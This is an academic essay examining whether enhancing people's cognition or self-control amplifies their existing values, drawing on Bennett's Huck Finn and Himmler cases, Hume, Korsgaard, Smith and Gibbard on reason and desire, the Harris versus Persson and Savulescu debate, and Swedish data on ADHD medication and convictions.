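The fraudster can become more harmful to strangers as *G* grows even if he wishes no one harm. He may have weights of 6, 3 and 1 like the woman in the illustration, love his family and give a little to famine relief. He would then fall outside the group Ahlskog excludes, because he profits from his clients' losses without valuing them. Suppose he spends all 60 of his own units on fraud, each of which reduces his clients' welfare by 1 unit, and each of his 10 charitable units does 1 unit of good. Strangers as a whole are worse off by 50. If *G* rises by half, he spends 90 units on fraud and gives 15, so they are worse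 off by 75.

People can also lose out from someone else's enhancement when no one commits a crime. If two equally able candidates for a job each put 60 units of effort into preparing, and each person's chance of getting the job equals their share of the total effort, both have a 50% chance. If only one of them takes a pill that raises her effort to 90, her chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. If both take it, each has a 50% chance again but has spent 30 more units of effort. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* finds that ethicists who write about cognitive enhancement often worry about this sort of unfairness.

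Competition sometimes helps third parties. If the two candidates are rival vaccine researchers, patients may benefit from the extra effort whoever wins. The candidates could also benefit if what they learn while preparing makes them better at the job they end up with. But these benefits depend on what people are competing over, which *G* and the three weights do not measure.

Ahlskog's examples of collective problems raise the same difficulty. He hopes that his proposals will help with climate change, antibiotic resistance and arms races, in which each party does what suits it and everyone ends up worse off. In a village where fishermen share a lake, each might spend 60 units of capacity on catching fish and 10 on protecting the stock. With 50% more capacity, divided the same way, each would spend 90 on catching fish and 15 on protection. If the lake could only just support the earlier catch,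 the extra 5 units of protection per person may not make up for the extra 30 units of fishing. The village could then run out of fish sooner, even with every fisherman doing more to protect the stock.

Loyalty to a narrow group can also hurt outsiders. Ahlskog cites evidence that children develop generosity towards their own group at about the same age as spite towards other groups, and that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, may increase both. A gang member who gives his friends 30 units of help may use some of it to help them drive out a rival gang. If his capacity rises by half, he gives his friends 45 units of help and can do more harm to the rival gang.

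## Self-control in people whose principles are worse than their feelings

Better self-control makes a person act less on impulse and more on plans. That helped the nurse who drank and picked fights, because his plans were better than his impulses, but some people have better impulses than plans. Aristotle raises this problem in book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, among other difficulties for the common opinion that self-control is good. He writes that if self-control makes a man stick to any opinion, it is bad when the opinion is false. His example is Neoptolemus, a young warrior in a play by Sophocles. Odysseus talks him into a plan that requires lying, but he gives it up because lying pains him so much. Aristotle thinks he deserves praise for this.

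Some sophists drew a more extreme conclusion, that folly and weak self-control together make a person virtuous. They argued that a fool thinks good things are bad, and a weak man does the opposite of what he thinks best, so a weak fool will do good. Aristotle calls the argument fallacious. One flaw is that fools are not wrong about everything. When a weak fool judges correctly, his weakness leads him to do wrong.

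### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

Much of the modern discussion starts from Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Bennett examines three people with what he calls a bad morality, meaning one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He contrasts morality with sympathy, by which he means every kind of fellow-feeling, including pity and reluctance to bring someone misfortune. These feelings differ from judgements about what one ought to do. For example, a mother may feel for her terrified child and still hand him to the doctor because she thinks she should.

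In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a Missouri boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty. He thinks he is helping to take property from Jim's owner, who has never done him any harm. He has never questioned slavery. He decides to report Jim and immediately feels better, but as he paddles away to do it, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he believes he has done wrong out of weakness. Bennett points out that every argument Huck considers favours turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling on Jim's side, which he never turns into a reason.

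Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, is Bennett's example of a man who acts on his principles instead. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had stood among hundreds of corpses and remained "decent fellows". Bennett takes him to mean that weak men stop feeling sympathy, whereas strong men feel it and kill anyway. He thinks Himmler also felt sympathy, overrode it, and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result.

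Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, held that God justly condemns people to eternal torment and that the saved will rejoice to see it. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tormented nobody. Bennett finds no sign of pity for the damned in Edwards's sermons, so Edwards seems to have had no inner conflict.

A pill that improved self-control would affect these three men differently. A man whose sympathy opposes his principles still acts on them if the principles and his self-control together move him more strongly than the sympathy does.

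- **Huck** might have a *p* of 5, a *c* of 2 and an *s* of 8. His total of 7 is too low, so he protects Jim. If the pill raises *c* to 4, the total is 9 and he turns Jim in.
- **Himmler**, as Bennett describes him, might have a *p* of 9 and a *c* of 3, with an *s* that is usually 6 but reaches 13 on a rare bad day. On that day he relents. If *c* rises to 5 he never does, and he becomes more reliable at mass murder.
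- **Edwards** has an *s* of about zero. Extra self-control would not change what he approves of, though it might help him finish more sermons.

The pill helps Huck act on what he judges to be right, at the expense of Jim's safety, which he wants for its own sake. So it amplifies his values if those are what he judges worth pursuing, but weakens them if those are what he wants for its own sake.

The historical Himmler may not fit Bennett's description. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, points out that earlier in the same speech Himmler restricted decency to people "of our own blood" and said it was a crime to worry about the others. Holton finds no evidence that he ever felt sympathy for his victims. Himmler complained of stomach pains as early as 1928, long before the murders, and blamed them on the strain of constantly disciplining himself. On this account he resembles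 Edwards more than Huck. Extra self-control could still have made him more dangerous by helping him overcome tiredness or the wish for an easier life. Some of his men probably had sympathies to overcome, since Himmler spoke of the danger of their "becoming soft" and having nervous breakdowns, and a drug that steadied them would have been useful to him.

### Acting well against one's own judgement

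Bennett's Huck is a soft-hearted boy whose feelings happen to lead him the right way. Arpaly (2002) gives him more credit in *Moral Worth*, arguing that people deserve moral praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, even if they do not recognise those reasons as moral ones. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim shares his language, his ignorance and his superstitions. He never reflects on this, but he begins to treat Jim as a person and even, to his own surprise, apologises to him. He is reluctant to betray Jim largely because Jim is a person, which is a good moral reason, although Huck doesn't know that it is one.

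Arpaly also considers whether Huck simply has poor self-control, but she assumes that he has a normal amount and that his concern for Jim is strong enough to overwhelm it. If a *c* of 2 is normal, a drug that treated an unusually weak-willed Huck by raising his *c* from 0 to 2 would leave Jim safe, and only enhancement beyond the normal level would put Jim in danger.

Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. Goebbels called them "weakness of will" and got over them easily. Arpaly imagines him so tired one evening that he gives in and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She thinks he would deserve hardly any praise, because his compassion is shallow and mostly a product of fatigue. But the acquaintance would still get out, and might have died if a stimulant had kept Goebbels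 alert that evening.

Following one's judgement is not always more rational either. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's view that when a person's best judgement is absurd, she can be significantly irrational in following it and only trivially irrational in acting against it.

Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes roughly the Huck that the pill would produce. This Huck has the same feelings as Twain's but overcomes them and turns Jim in. Rudy-Hiller also imagines a young admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand who believes in selfishness but is generous by habit. One day she notices the mismatch and uses willpower to refuse to volunteer for a charity. Rudy-Hiller thinks both deserve blame, even though neither is acting on what they really care about.

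He explains this by saying that someone can be in the grip of a norm without accepting it. For example, a person who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to them. If Huck is in the grip of Missouri's norms in this way, extra self-control makes him better at carrying out his neighbours' values rather than his own, and the harm it does depends on what they happened to teach him. One could object that Huck does care about something that favours reporting his friend, such as property rights. Rudy-Hiller replies that almost any action can be traced to some care or other if described loosely enough. That is a fair warning, but Huck feels "light as a feather" after deciding to report his friend, so he may well care about being honest with the friend's owner.

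Holton doubts that Huck acts against his own judgement. For his public readings, Twain added a line in which Huck cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong. On Holton's interpretation, Huck has no settled judgement and merely fails to keep his resolution to turn Jim in. But Huck had also made an earlier resolution, when he first came across Jim on the run and promised not to tell anyone. A pill for sticking to resolutions might have kept Jim safe throughout if Huck had taken it that day, but it would have sent Jim back to slavery if he had taken it just before he set off in the canoe.

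Holton also thinks that people rarely act for a moral reason without being aware of it, because they like to think well of themselves and so have a strong motive to notice such reasons. But he accepts that people often do the right thing because they fail to act on a mistaken judgement. These cases are enough to raise the worry about self-control, whether or not anyone deserves praise for them.

### When the feelings are worse

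Huck's story is persuasive partly because modern readers share his feelings and reject his principles. Other people have decent principles and bad feelings. Arpaly mentions those who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of a different race appears. The numbers for Huck could also fit such a man. His belief in equality has a strength of 5, his self-control adds 2, and his fear of the stranger is 8, so he crosses. With the pill, he stays on the same side. A brain-imaging study suggests that control likewise works in both directions, helping cheats to be honest and honest people to cheat.

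Bennett himself wants people to have principles. They can help someone through a spell of anger, meanness or depression, when sympathy is weak, and he says he does not give his own sympathies a "blank cheque". For example, he thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have let his feelings turn him into a pacifist. Feelings can also be partial, like the gang member's loyalty to his friends, or cruel. In a comic story by Twain that Holton describes, a man kills his conscience and then kills thirty-eight people in a fortnight over old grudges.

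A critic could say that feelings are cruel or partial at least as often as principles are. Neither Bennett nor Arpaly tries to count, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But their examples suggest that feelings are likely to do better when the victims are close at hand and the accepted principles are bad. Huck lived alongside Jim, in a society where hardly anyone challenged slavery. Bennett also cites the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist after what he experienced there. Feelings are probably a worse guide to the treatment of strangers and people far away. For example, a fraudster who knows his clients only as account numbers will not feel much that could stop him.

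Owen's change of mind points to another cost of strong self-control. His feelings led him to give up one of his principles, and someone who can always push such feelings aside may keep a bad principle for longer, though a person can also restrain a feeling for the moment and think about it later. Huck was bad at that kind of thinking. After saving Jim, he decided to stop bothering about right and wrong, and it never occurred to him that he might have been wrong about slavery.

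### Weakness of will as a safeguard

If bad people often fail to do what they set out to do, their weakness protects everyone else, and it can do so even when they have no sympathy for anyone. A contented fraudster takes less money from his clients if he gets bored with forging statements and watches television instead.

This protection is greatest against plans that need long effort. Suppose a fraud takes 100 days to prepare, and each day there is a 1% chance that the fraudster gives up for good. His chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a pill cuts the daily chance of giving up to 0.1%, he finishes about 90% of the time. For a fraud that takes a single day, the same pill raises his chance only from 99% to 99.9%. These figures are only illustrative, since real people have good and bad weeks and sometimes return to plans they have dropped, but small gains in perseverance add up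 over a long project.

They add up for good projects too. A vaccine researcher with the same tendency to give up would also go from 37% to 90%. Weakness of will hinders everybody, so it is a worthwhile safeguard only where the plans it stops are, on the whole, worse than those people carry out despite it.

It also works badly when other people can make up for one person's lapse. Jim escaped the two slave hunters because only Huck could tell them who was on the raft. If a guard in a large organisation loses his nerve, his commander may send someone else or stand behind him until he does the job. Deadlines, orders and supervision supply much of the discipline that the individual lacks.

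Weakness of will does not protect against impulsive violence and is often part of the cause. Twain remembered seeing, at the age of ten, a man throw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man for doing something awkwardly. The enslaved man died within an hour. The attacker had no long plan that weakness of will might have made him abandon. He thought, as his neighbours did, that he had a right to own people, but a few seconds of restraint would have saved a life without any change in his principles. He presumably did not want to lose a worker, and according to Twain nobody in the village approved of the killing.

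People also do terrible things because they are too weak to refuse. A recruit may think it wrong to shoot prisoners but go along with it because his comrades are watching. Enhancing his self-control might help him say no. But the conflict may not last. Holton notes that people whose conduct clashes with their judgement often change the judgement, and he cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister's examples of people who came to believe in the atrocities they were committing. Once the recruit believes the shootings are right, the same enhancement will help him carry them out.

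## Whether better reasoning changes what a person wants

The recruit who comes to believe in the shootings changes his values because his conduct clashed with them. People also change their values by reasoning, and a drug that improved reasoning might help them do so. If it did, *v* would change as *e* rose, and the amplification claim would be false for reasoning even if it were true for planning.

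"Changing one's mind" can mean several things, though, including correcting a false belief. Suppose the fraudster counts his own gains six times as heavily as his clients' losses. A fraud will bring him 50 units of welfare, and he thinks his clients will lose only 200, because he assumes insurance will cover the rest. The gain is worth 6 × 50 = 300 to him, so he goes ahead. If he then works out that there is no insurance and the loss is 400, he stops, although he cares about his clients no more than before.

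He might also notice that two of his aims conflict. Say he wants his daughter to trust him when she grows up, but he plans to open false accounts in her name. Thinking it through may lead him to drop either aim. Or he might change a final aim, something he wants for its own sake, and start to care more about his clients.

A man who did not care at all about his clients' losses would carry on no matter what he learned about the insurance. So the worry about capable villains depends mostly on whether reasoning can change a person's final aims.

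### Hume on reason and the passions

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". He meant that people use reasoning to learn how things are and how to get what they want, but their desires come from somewhere else. On his view, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. He concluded that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be making a mistake in reasoning.

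In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (2007) gives a more everyday example. A man is deciding whether to go to the shop. One reason to go is that he can buy cigarettes there, and a reason to buy them is that he would enjoy smoking them. If someone asks why enjoyment should count, he has no further answer. A better reasoner would consider more factors, such as the risk of cancer, but she would still have to give weight to something without an argument for it.

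Gibbard also draws on G. E. Moore, who argued a century earlier that two people could agree on all the facts of science and still disagree about morality. They might disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. One of them may be wrong without being ignorant or illogical.

Reasoning still matters a great deal on this view, because a person's starting points often conflict. Gibbard's example is Richard Zeckhauser's version of Russian roulette, in which a player who has to fire a six-chamber revolver at himself can pay to have a bullet removed. Most people say they would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, because removing the only bullet would make them safe.

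But the four-bullet game gives the player the same chances as a game in two stages. In the first, he faces three bullets, cannot buy his way out, and has a 1/2 chance of surviving. If he survives, he faces two bullets and has a 2/3 chance. His overall chance is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as it is with four bullets. If he pays to remove both bullets in the second stage, his overall chance rises to 1/2, as it does when he removes one bullet out of four. Money is of little use to him if he dies, so he should pay as much to remove one bullet out of four as he would to remove both of two, which is surely more than he would pay to remove one. Gibbard accepts that experts dispute the principles behind this argument. Someone who follows it will change what he is willing to pay, but he will still want to live and to keep his money.

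In the theory behind the example, consistency does little to limit what a person values. According to classical decision theory, a person with consistent policies acts as if they gave each possible outcome a value *u*, multiplied it by their estimate of its probability *p*, and chose the option with the largest total, Σ*pu*. Gibbard notes that these values need not measure pleasure. They need not measure anything good, either. If we multiply every *u* by −1 for a charity worker with perfectly consistent preferences, we get someone who ranks everything in the opposite order and is just as consistent.

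Reflection can also weaken a scruple. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary philosopher in Kant's tradition, imagines a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. After his death, the lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. Nobody would know if she destroyed it. She would hate herself for doing so, but she has read Hume, and she knows that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally do harm, which this one would not. Once she understands where her disapproval comes from, it seems ill-founded to her, and she may destroy a will that she would have handed over if she had reflected less.

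The lawyer's final aims need not have changed. She may simply have stopped following a rule that got in the way of the good she already wanted to do. A fraudster could use the same reasoning to drop his last qualms, with a worse result.

### Korsgaard and Smith on where reason leads

Korsgaard thinks Hume's account is incomplete because people can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle, and she thinks they find it in a practical identity, her term for a description under which they value themselves, such as mother, doctor or Catholic. A doctor, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because she could not live with herself as a doctor if she revealed them.

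Most of these identities are accidents of birth or choice, and people can give them up. But they need some identity, because without one they would have no reasons and could not act. This need comes from being human, that is, an animal that reflects. So, Korsgaard argues, anyone who takes any of their reasons seriously must also value their own humanity, which is the source of those reasons. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, a later restatement, she says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

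Korsgaard admits that it is hard to get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Someone could meet the requirement to act on a principle by following the desire of the moment, or by pursuing their own lifelong interests, as an egoist does. Consistency doesn't force an egoist to share other people's reasons either. He can admit that their humanity matters to them, just as his own matters to him, and still act only on his own interests. Korsgaard's answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons are public in a similar way, so anyone who understands another person's plea as a reason already feels some of its force.

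This seems too optimistic about fraudsters. A good con man understands well why his victim needs the money, and he uses that understanding to choose his story. Perhaps he does not grasp the victim's need as a *reason* in Korsgaard's full sense, but then one would have to show that this failure is a mistake in reasoning.

Sharon Street, who defends a Humean view, objects to an earlier step, the claim that anyone who acts must value their humanity. She asks what "must" means here. If the claim is a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, the argument relies on the kind of truth Korsgaard set out to do without. If it is only part of the definition of an agent, as having children is part of the definition of a parent, it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A defender of Korsgaard can reply that some means are necessary for every end. People have to be alive to do anything, so everyone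 with any aims has a reason to protect their own life and probably some of their freedom. That reply is plausible, but the fraudster already protects his own life and freedom, and although better reasoning would help him do that, he would need a separate argument to make him care about anyone else's.

Michael Smith reaches a moral conclusion without Korsgaard's argument about identity. He holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational. Fully rational people would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and would have deliberated well, which includes making their desires more coherent and unified. Someone who wants to help his neighbour, his cousin and his old teacher may come to want to help people in general, because the general desire makes sense of the others. Smith expects that fully rational people would converge on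 the same desires whatever they wanted at the start. In later work he argues that an ideal agent would want to help others use their rational capacities and would not want to interfere with them.

Smith's evidence for convergence is that argument has settled some moral disagreements. Slavery is the obvious example, since Huck's neighbours took it for granted and hardly anyone now defends it. But people gave up slavery for many reasons, including wars and laws, and some had held false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Convergence that came from correcting those beliefs would be consistent with Hume's view. Convergence would support Smith over Hume only if it continued after everyone agreed on the facts.

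### Caligula and the eccentrics

The standard test case comes from *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard's 1999 review of Korsgaard's lectures. Gibbard imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, has all the facts right, and has thought through everything that follows from his aims.

In his later lectures, Gibbard explains that incoherent plans are faulty because they cannot all be carried out, as when a man plans to be both in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya today. More generally, plans are inconsistent if no complete plan for living, covering every situation a person might face, could include them all. Caligula passes this test easily, because he can plan to do whatever causes the most suffering in every situation.

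Korsgaard would reply that Caligula has not reflected far enough. On her view, he values his own humanity, at least implicitly, and if reasons are public, he cannot treat his victims' humanity as worthless. Smith could say that the desire to torture would not survive in a fully unified set of desires, since Caligula presumably hates his own pain. But Caligula can hate his own pain and want others to suffer without contradiction. If his aims really are stable under full reflection, Smith would have to give up the claim that fully rational people's desires converge, and also the kind of reasons he believes in, which depend on that claim.

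Street accepts that such a Caligula would have reason to torture people. She tries to make this less shocking by pointing out that real people are very unlikely to have such perfectly harmonious attitudes, and that he would seem more alien if we imagined him in full detail. Everyone else could also have excellent reasons to stop him.

Caligula belongs to a group that Street calls ideally coherent eccentrics. Others in the group want above all to count blades of grass or to clasp their hands. Derek Parfit imagined the best known, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way except that he does not mind what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with, and that most of us agree as much as we do because we share a human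 nature.

One reply is that the man with Future Tuesday Indifference is less coherent than he seems. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with Street, describes her distinction between two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged, so his earlier self must plot in advance to make sure his Tuesday self goes through with it. Someone this divided is not very consistent, and better planning would only help one part of him against another.

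This reply doesn't work against a man who remains indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. One can still object that his distinction is arbitrary, because pain on Tuesday is just as bad as pain on Wednesday. If good reasoning includes giving up arbitrary distinctions, it can change final aims. It might make a fraudster wonder why his family's savings should matter when his clients' do not. A Humean can answer that the fraudster loves his family, and that love is not a mistake about who is more important. Whether people drop distinctions they can't justify depends on their psychology as much as on logic. Some people are embarrassed by such distinctions, and others invent a justification.

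Even if moral truths exist, that would not settle whether better reasoning changes what a person wants. Street compares someone who believes in moral truths independent of all our attitudes to someone who has bought one ticket in a huge lottery. So many sets of values are coherent that we should expect ours to be wrong. One objection is that, unlike with lottery tickets, we have no reason to think every set of values is equally likely to be right. But a villain who judges those odds by his own convictions will probably conclude that his values are the right ones.

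The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same claim about all intelligent agents, including artificial ones. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Like Gibbard's Caligula example, the thesis is about which combinations are possible. It does not imply that a particular agent will keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent.

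Unlike Caligula, real people have many aims that fit together badly, so they have more inconsistencies to resolve by reasoning. That is encouraging if their better aims are also their stronger ones. A man who is mostly kind but has one inherited prejudice may reason his way out of it. But someone who is mostly cruel and occasionally feels a pang for his victims could become more consistent by overcoming that sympathy.

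### Racism, false beliefs and motives

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2010) argues on more practical grounds that better thinking makes people better. He claims that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, along with old methods such as education and good upbringing. He is answering Douglas's example of weakening a racial aversion.

Harris thinks such an aversion probably rests on false beliefs about the group, or on reckless generalising from a few cases, rather than being a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. If so, the natural remedy is education and clear thinking, perhaps aided by cognitive enhancers. A landlord who refuses black tenants because he believes they are less likely to pay the rent may change his policy when he looks at the figures properly.

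Persson and Savulescu cite research suggesting that people register a stranger's race automatically, as a by-product of mental mechanisms that evolved to detect alliances. Harris replies that if everybody has these mechanisms but only a minority are virulent racists, the mechanisms cannot be very powerful. He adds that racism has declined dramatically over the past hundred years through education, public disapproval, new knowledge and legislation.

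Education and new knowledge support Harris's view, but disapproval and legislation can work without changing anyone's beliefs. A landlord who fears a fine may let the flat to a black family while his beliefs stay the same. Harris says that racist behaviour matters more than racist belief, so he can welcome this, but it is not evidence that better reasoning changed the landlord's behaviour. Harris also wants people to recognise their prejudices and learn to be ashamed of them, but someone who recognises a prejudice will be ashamed of it only if he already cares about being fair.

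The argument about racism shows that correcting false beliefs can improve conduct, perhaps a great deal. Hume would agree, since he thought a passion could be unreasonable when it rested on a false belief. But the argument gives no reason to expect that a racist who had all the facts, and simply wanted his own group to dominate, would come to want something else.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) accept that knowledge can reduce racism but deny that it is enough, because being morally good also involves wanting to do good strongly enough to overpower selfish, nepotistic and xenophobic impulses. Harris admits that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. Persson and Savulescu ask how cognitive enhancement could help these people, who by assumption already know what is right.

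This is a good answer to the suggestion that people need only more knowledge. It is a weaker objection to cognitive enhancement in general, because a drug might improve self-control as well as reasoning. More control over fear could help the man who believes in equality but crosses the road, though it would not help someone who has no wish to treat people equally.

Persson and Savulescu's example of paedophilia is harder for Harris to answer. Drugs that suppress sex hormones can reduce a paedophile's desire and thereby his risk of offending, and they argue that no cognitive enhancement is as effective. Many such men presumably know that acting on the desire would be wrong, and the desire does not rest on a factual mistake. More self-control might help them resist the desire, but it would not remove it.

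They also suspect that anti-racism is often a façade. They point to the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as evidence that underlying xenophobia can flare up, for instance when resources are scarce. Harris could interpret these cases differently. In both places, propaganda told people that their neighbours were about to attack them, and some of the killers may have believed it. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know what people would have done if they had not believed the propaganda.

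The historical record is no clearer. Persson and Savulescu say that people have improved morally very little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, compared with the progress in technology. But they also quote Steven Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had killed the same proportion of people as wars in a typical tribal society, there would have been two billion deaths instead of 100 million. That twentyfold difference came about without moral bioenhancement. It may be due more to police forces and courts, or to better reasoning about the consequences of violence, than to better motives, and death counts alone can't separate these explanations.

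The two sides disagree less about the value of imagination, but imagining how others feel is different from caring how they feel. Harris recommends learning to imagine what our conduct is like for other people. Persson and Savulescu use "empathy" for this ability to imagine vividly how someone else thinks and feels, and they distinguish it from sympathetic concern, which means wanting others to feel good rather than suffer. Caligula would need a good deal of empathy in this sense to torture people effectively. A fraudster who becomes better at imagining his clients' feelings may pity them, or he may find out which clients are too ashamed to go to the police.

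Persson and Savulescu do not rule out cognitive means. They write that if these turned out to be enough, contrary to what they believe, that would be "all well and good". Harris claims only that moral enhancement must *in large part* be cognitive. The two sides disagree about how much wrongdoing comes from error and how much from bad or weak motives, and neither can settle that by choosing examples. Research on bias is also a problem for Harris, since clever people may use their reasoning to defend what they already believe.

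### Whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated

Carter and Gordon object to the terms of the debate. They argue that anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement, properly understood, must partly aim at moral improvement, and vice versa. They don't claim that either kind of enhancement is sufficient for the other.

They think an enhancement is cognitive only if it aims at cognitive flourishing, which Persson and Savulescu wrongly equate with acquiring as much knowledge as possible. They describe Derek, who spends nearly all his time memorising sports statistics. He knows more facts than most people, but he neglects his relationships and can't make sensible everyday decisions, so he lacks practical wisdom, or knowledge of how to live well. Another character, Matilda, knows a lot of science, but she asks a newspaper columnist how to live and accepts a long list of good advice without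 wondering why any of it is true. She is missing theoretical wisdom, a deep understanding of important matters. If wisdom is part of cognitive flourishing and is also morally good in itself, then making someone wiser enhances them both cognitively and morally.

To support the claim that wisdom is morally good, Carter and Gordon cite Dennis Whitcomb's observation that every writer on wisdom he knows of assumes, at least tacitly, that a wise person cannot be wicked. They acknowledge in a footnote that Whitcomb himself has doubts about this assumption. They also concede that a person may know how to live well and fail to do it.

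The argument resembles the one about defining self-control as conformity to social norms. If cognitive enhancement has to aim at wisdom, and wisdom excludes wickedness, then the fraudster's focus pill is at best a poor example of cognitive enhancement, but he can still take it. Carter and Gordon have shown something about what a person who wants to improve minds should aim for. A company that only wants to sell a focus drug may not have that aim, and the drug's effects do not depend on the company's aims.

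Their argument in the other direction concerns emotions. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which involve emotions such as gratitude, anger and guilt. Many philosophers think emotions are judgements or at least include them. Martha Nussbaum, for example, holds that to be angry with someone is to judge that they have wronged you. If emotions do involve judgements, moral enhancement without any cognitive element makes no sense.

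Reasoning can change what a person feels, as one of Gibbard's examples shows. A man feels a flash of resentment because someone has taken the piece of cake he was hoping for. He then reflects that the other person had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may fade, which probably also changes what he does next. But he already accepts that people have equal claims to cake. Someone who thought all the cake was rightfully his could go through the same steps and stay angry. The word "cognitive" is also used both for the judgements in emotions and for capacities such as memory and attention. An emotion may contain a judgement without becoming more accurate, or more generous, in a person with a better memory or a longer attention span.

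Carter and Gordon would rather drop the two labels and ask how well each proposed enhancement improves the trait in question and what else it changes. They would also ask whether it will lead people to treat each other better or worse, in what circumstances, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. A company testing a reasoning drug could begin by asking volunteers what they want before they take it and again a year later. It would have to recruit some volunteers who do not already wish other people well.

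## Evidence on attention, self-control and misconduct

Doctors prescribe drugs that improve attention and impulse control, mainly to people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Sweden keeps national registers of prescriptions and criminal convictions, so researchers there can compare how often patients break the law on and off the drugs. Overall, patients have fewer convictions while taking them. If the drugs mostly amplified existing aims, patients with criminal aims should offend more while taking them.

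### ADHD medication and convictions

In *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed 148,581 people in Sweden for up to two years after a new diagnosis of ADHD. About 57% started medication within three months, nearly always methylphenidate. The crime analysis covers only the 89,672 people who were at least 15, the age of criminal responsibility. Those on medication had 65.1 first convictions per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), compared with 76.1 for those not on it. The rate ratio was 0.87, or a rate about 13% lower. When the researchers also counted repeat convictions, the ratio was 0.75.

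Zhang and colleagues had only records of what patients and doctors chose to do, so they used target trial emulation. They described the trial they would have liked to run and arranged the existing data to resemble it. That trial would have randomly split patients into two halves and compared them, telling one half to start medication within three months of diagnosis and stay on it, and the other never to start.

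On the day of diagnosis, nobody has yet broken either instruction, so the researchers made two copies of each person's record and assigned one to each instruction. If a woman collects her first prescription in week six, her "never start" copy leaves the study that week, and her "start" copy stays in for as long as she keeps taking the drug. Copying the records avoids an error that would come from sorting people by whether they ever took medication. A man who went to prison in week four might never have started treatment, so the medicated group would have looked law-abiding partly because its members had stayed out of trouble long enough to join it.

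The copies do not leave at random, because people who stop taking a drug may also be people whose lives are going badly. To correct for this, the researchers gave extra weight to remaining copies that resembled the ones that had left. If patients of a certain kind had a one in four chance of still following the instruction, each one who did counted as four.

The weights adjusted for age, education, psychiatric diagnoses, past convictions, other prescriptions and hospital visits, but not for anything missing from the registers. For example, a man who decides to change how he lives may both take his pills and stop stealing, and no register records that decision. As a check, Zhang and colleagues looked at type 1 diabetes, which the drugs should not affect, and found no significant difference. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but such a decision would not change anyone's risk of diabetes,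 so the check could not detect that kind of bias.

"First conviction" here means the first one after diagnosis, and 37% of the people in the crime analysis already had a record. The drop in convictions was clearest among them, and the paper reports no significant drop among people with no earlier convictions. So the drugs seem mainly to help people who had already been convicted, perhaps because their ADHD was more severe.

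Zhang and colleagues suggest that medication lowers crime by making people less impulsive, for instance by curbing aggression. If so, this would be reallocation, as with the nurse who drank and picked fights. Patients would keep the same aims but have fewer criminal convictions.

Medication could reduce total crime while increasing planned crime. For example, a group might commit 90 impulsive crimes and 10 planned ones without medication. If medication prevented a fifth of the impulsive crimes but increased planned crimes by half, the group would commit 72 impulsive crimes and 15 planned ones. The total would fall by 13%, the same as in the Swedish data. These numbers are invented, but the study would not reveal such a pattern because it counted convictions of every kind together.

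Convictions also depend on getting caught. A fraudster whose forged statements become more consistent may steal as much as ever but avoid conviction, and would then appear in the register as an improvement. Better evasion probably explains little of the overall fall, because rates of substance misuse and transport accidents, which come from medical records rather than convictions, also fell, by 15% and 12%. But it could matter a good deal for the few patients whose crimes depend on concealment.

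### Wider prescribing and milder cases

These results concern treatment, not enhancement. *Functional Impairments and Adverse Outcomes Associated with ADHD* describes an earlier Swedish study in which the odds of a violent conviction were 4.6 times as high for people with ADHD as for matched controls. After adjustment for other disorders and school failure, the odds were still 2.7 times as high, so people with ADHD had more room to improve than most people do.

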